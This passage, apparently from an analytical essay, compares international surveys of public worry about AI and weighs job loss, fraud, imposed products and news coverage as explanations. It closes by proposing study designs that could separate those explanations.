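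Gillespie and colleagues compared the same 17 countries in 2022 and late 2024. The share of people at least moderately worried about AI rose from 49% to 62% overall, and it rose in 15 of the countries. Concern about particular risks, such as hacking, misinformation and job loss, rose in only nine. They set a minimum size for reporting a difference, so there may have been smaller rises elsewhere. Still, in several countries people seem to have become more worried about AI in general without becoming much more concerned about particular risks. That would make sense if alarm spread first and people found reasons for it later.

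There is no column for imposition because Edelman has published only one set of answers on whether people feel AI is being forced on them. The dates when companies added AI to their products are a rough substitute, and most came too late to explain the 2023 jump.

### Whether countries with the same products worry equally

Companies release much the same AI products in many countries. If people worry because they got AI without asking for it, people in countries with the same products should have reacted similarly. Worry should be highest where people expect the most job losses if job loss explains it, and where people most fear criminals if fraud does. If news and politics matter most, worry should vary with media coverage and trust in government.

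In October 2025, Edelman asked people whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI, and whether business leaders were fully honest with employees about job cuts. The last column of the table is from Gillespie and colleagues, who asked about AI's benefits and risks roughly a year earlier.

| Country | Embrace AI | Reject AI | Think leaders aren't fully honest about job cuts | Think AI's benefits outweigh its risks |
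| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 17% | 49% | 70% | 35% |
| Britain | 18% | 46% | 69% | 37% |
| Germany | 16% | 42% | 62% | 37% |
| Brazil | 35% | 24% | 56% | 44% |
| China | 54% | 10% | 39% | 69% |

Americans, Britons and Germans use much the same products and gave similar answers. Brazil is a better comparison than China, where people mostly use Chinese AI products and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Brazilians use the same American software as Germans, and Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp in Brazil in October 2024, several months before it did so in Germany. Yet Brazilians were twice as likely as Germans to embrace AI. If imposition causes hostility, it apparently does so only in combination with something else, such as doubt that AI will be useful.

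People can embrace AI and still worry about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Brazilians worried about AI rose from 49% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, one of the largest increases anywhere. Brazilians' willingness to rely on AI fell from 67% to 53% over the same period. Edelman found that Brazilians' trust in AI rose after 2023, so it may have dropped and then recovered, as it seems to have done elsewhere.

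The five countries fall into the same order for rejecting AI and for doubting that leaders are honest about job cuts, which fits the job explanation. But they fall into nearly the same order in the last column, which isn't about jobs, so people who dislike AI may give gloomier answers to every question about it.

Other evidence counts against job loss as the reason worry differs between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that in almost every country the top concern was cybersecurity or the loss of human contact. Job loss came first, or tied for first, in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, all among the seven countries most willing to trust AI. In emerging economies, 46% of people said they had seen or experienced job losses from AI, compared with 34% in advanced economies.

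In Ipsos figures reported by Stanford HAI, 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, which fits their dislike of it. In Japan, more than 60% expected a net gain in jobs, yet 70% of the Japanese people whom Gillespie and colleagues surveyed were worried about AI. The job figures should be read with some caution because Stanford HAI printed a chart of a different question beside them.

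Fear of crime is high nearly everywhere, so it can't explain why countries differ. Cybersecurity was the most common concern across the 47 countries, at 85%. Fear of crime could still have raised worry about AI everywhere at once, but then American worry about identity theft should have risen too.

Trust in government fits better, but only for some countries. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among 30 countries. Japan was next at 32%. Britain was also low, at 39%, while Singapore reached 81%. But Brazil and Germany had nearly the same level of trust, at 48% and 49%, even though their people feel very differently about AI.

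Advanced and emerging economies differ much more in how many people expect benefits from AI than in how many worry about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were concerned about its risks. But 90% in emerging economies expected benefits, compared with 79% in advanced ones, and 82% said they had already seen or experienced benefits, compared with 65%. All four explanations are about fears, so none of them explains much of this difference.

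Some of these national differences are older than ChatGPT. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that the countries already differed in how often people described AI in each of the title's four ways. So if Germans are warier than Brazilians today, the cause may long predate 2022. A comparison of countries can therefore test explanations for the rise in worry only if it compares how much worry changed in each.

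### Translation and answering styles

Some of the differences between countries may come from the questions. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, only about a quarter of Japanese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, one of the lowest shares of any country surveyed. In late 2024, 70% of Japanese respondents told Gillespie and colleagues that they were worried. Opinion may have worsened in between, but the Japanese word for "nervous" may also suggest a stronger or more private feeling than the word for "worried". The surveys also counted answers differently, since the 70% includes people who were only moderately worried.

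Question wording can affect results even within one survey series. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin American surveys, attributes part of an unusually high fear of AI-related job loss in 2018 to that year's question, which covered the risk to people's families as well as themselves.

A readiness to agree with pollsters may have inflated the Chinese answers on imposition. It would raise the figures for hope and fear alike, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. Gillespie and colleagues found that 82% of respondents in emerging economies were optimistic about AI and 56% were worried, a gap of 26 points in favour of optimism. In advanced economies, 61% were optimistic and 64% were worried, a gap of three points the other way. This difference is too large for a habit of agreeing to explain.

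Other respondents avoid the ends of a scale. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson (1995) found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the midpoint more often than Americans did. This habit doesn't seem to have distorted Edelman's figures on embracing and rejecting AI, because the share who did neither was similar in every country, from 34% in the United States to 42% in Germany. But Chinese respondents may hesitate to tell a pollster that they reject something their government promotes.

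Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues (2004) developed a way to correct for such differences. They asked people to rate invented characters in short stories as well as themselves. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the same characters. A pollster could do this for AI by asking people in each country how worried an invented character is, such as a clerk who uses a chatbot every day and sometimes loses sleep over her job.

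Online samples in emerging economies skew towards young and urban people. This matters less here because, according to Stanford HAI, the differences between countries in Gillespie and colleagues' survey remained after controlling for age and education.

### The reasons people give

If fear for jobs drives the worry, people should name job loss most often. If fraud drives it, they should mostly name scams and stolen identities, and if the cause is AI being imposed on them, they should mostly complain about having no choice. If news coverage drives it, their reasons are hard to predict, because people could pick up any fear from the news.

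| Survey | How people answered | Top answer | Job loss | Fraud and crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civiqs, August 2025 | In their own words | False or mistaken output, 21% | Fifth, 9% | Malicious use second, 14%; deepfakes and identity fraud sixth, 8% |
| Travis M., October 2025 | Rated each of 16 concerns | Misinformation | Fourth | Scams and manipulation second |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Flagged any of 20 harms, then rated them | Job loss, 64% | First | Criminal use among the most common |

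Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), from an American polling firm, reports what people wrote when asked in what ways they thought AI was unsafe. Civiqs sorted each answer into a single category, based on the concern expressed most strongly. The word "unsafe" probably steered people away from mentioning jobs, since most people wouldn't call unemployment a safety problem. The ranking also depended on how Civiqs divided the categories. Malicious use and deepfakes together make up 22%, so combining them would have put deliberate abuse narrowly ahead of false output, the top category.

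In *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, 403 Americans rated their concern about each item on a fixed list. They were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Job loss came fourth, close enough behind that its rank may be partly due to chance. About half the participants also read longer descriptions with vivid examples, such as criminals cloning a child's voice to get money from a parent, and these could have raised their concern.

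The AI developer Anthropic (2026) published by far the largest of these surveys, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear overall and in every state. Nationally, 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for thinking and 52% feared misinformation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI, but a company trying to make AI look harmless would be unlikely to publish this result.

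Anthropic counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried, so a widespread but mild fear could rank above a stronger one that fewer people shared. It asked people to choose their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. It warns that the figures for hopes and fears aren't comparable.

An invented example shows how much the question format could matter. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 are very afraid of misinformation, scams and surveillance and slightly afraid of job loss, while the other 40 fear only job loss. If they can select every fear, job loss comes first with 100%, and the other three get 60% each. If they can choose only three, job loss falls to 40% and comes last, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

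None of the three surveys published a category for having AI forced on you. Civiqs's respondents could have raised it, but the 12% who worried most about a lack of control and regulation meant oversight of AI companies, not a way to turn the software off. The closest complaint is in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, where 83% were concerned about losing human contact, such as the option to speak to a person when they need a service. In the same survey, 55% said they had seen or experienced this loss, more than for any other harm.

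People also give many reasons that fall outside all three popular explanations. False information ranked first in two of the surveys in the table, and dependence on AI ranked second in Anthropic's. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change or cyberterrorism.

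People who worry about one danger tend to worry about the others too. In Travis M.'s study, the average correlation between any two of the 16 concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The study's analysis attributed about 50% of the variation in the answers to a single underlying factor. That factor may be a general unease about AI, which people express through whatever items a pollster lists. It may also partly reflect some people's habit of choosing high numbers.

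### Why a stated reason is not a cause

People often don't know what changed their minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned the position.

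Someone who became uneasy after a month of alarming headlines in 2023 might tell a pollster that AI will take people's jobs. The reason is sensible and may be sincere, but they might have given it before the headlines too. McClain and Park note that job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in 2021. Job loss can explain the later rise in worry only if more people came to fear it or it began to matter more to them.

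Experience with AI doesn't seem to be the main source of the fear either. Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. Daily users may have been less worried to begin with. But many of the worried non-users can't have learned the fear by watching AI do their own work, so they probably got it from colleagues, employers or the news. News coverage could then be part of the cause even when people give job loss as their reason.

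### Studies that would separate the explanations

Most research on attitudes to AI can't separate what caused people's attitudes from the reasons they give for them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% (about 31) used survey experiments. These experiments, like the ones that told workers about automation, can show that a piece of information changes answers within minutes, but they can't show what changed a whole country's opinion over several months.

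A panel survey that began before a major product release would help more. Researchers would ask people about their jobs, news habits, fear of scams and whether they felt AI was being forced on them, then measure their worry before and after the release. A rise mainly among people in exposed occupations would favour the job explanation, while a rise mainly among people who followed the news closely, whatever their occupation, would favour news coverage. The Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues can't show this, because each drew a new sample.

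Pew may already have the data to show who became more concerned. Its December 2022 and August 2023 surveys each questioned about 11,000 members of a panel that was not much larger, so thousands of people probably answered both, and their answers could be linked.

Staggered release dates allow another test. Meta's assistant reached WhatsApp users in Brazil about five months before it reached those in Germany. If worry had risen by six points in the country that got a product first, and by three points over the same months in the country that did not have it yet, the estimated effect of the release would be three points. This works only if worry would otherwise have changed equally in both countries, which is doubtful for Brazil and Germany. Comparing regions of one country, or groups of users that a company picks at random, would be safer.

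David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used this kind of event to study work, though they did not measure worry. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023, they compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' code output dropped sharply for a couple of days. *Will AI Take My Job?* recommends panel data or designs built around events for studying fear of job loss in Latin America.

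The cleanest test of imposition is still a randomised opt-out, in which half of a product's users get an off switch. Both groups would read the same news, face the same job market and receive the same scam calls, so any lasting difference in worry would come from having the choice. Microsoft and Google have hundreds of millions of users, enough to detect even a small effect. For example, if 50% of users without the switch were worried, compared with 47% of those with it, researchers would need about 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence.

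*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment that comes fairly close. Researchers randomly assigned people to use social media with one of four AI features, such as a chat assistant or suggested replies, or with none, and asked for their views on AI before and afterwards. On one of these questions, no feature had an effect clearly different from zero. The largest effect was 0.23 points, with a 7% probability of arising by chance if the feature had no effect. But the experiment didn't vary whether people could refuse the features, so it can't show how much the lack of a choice matters.
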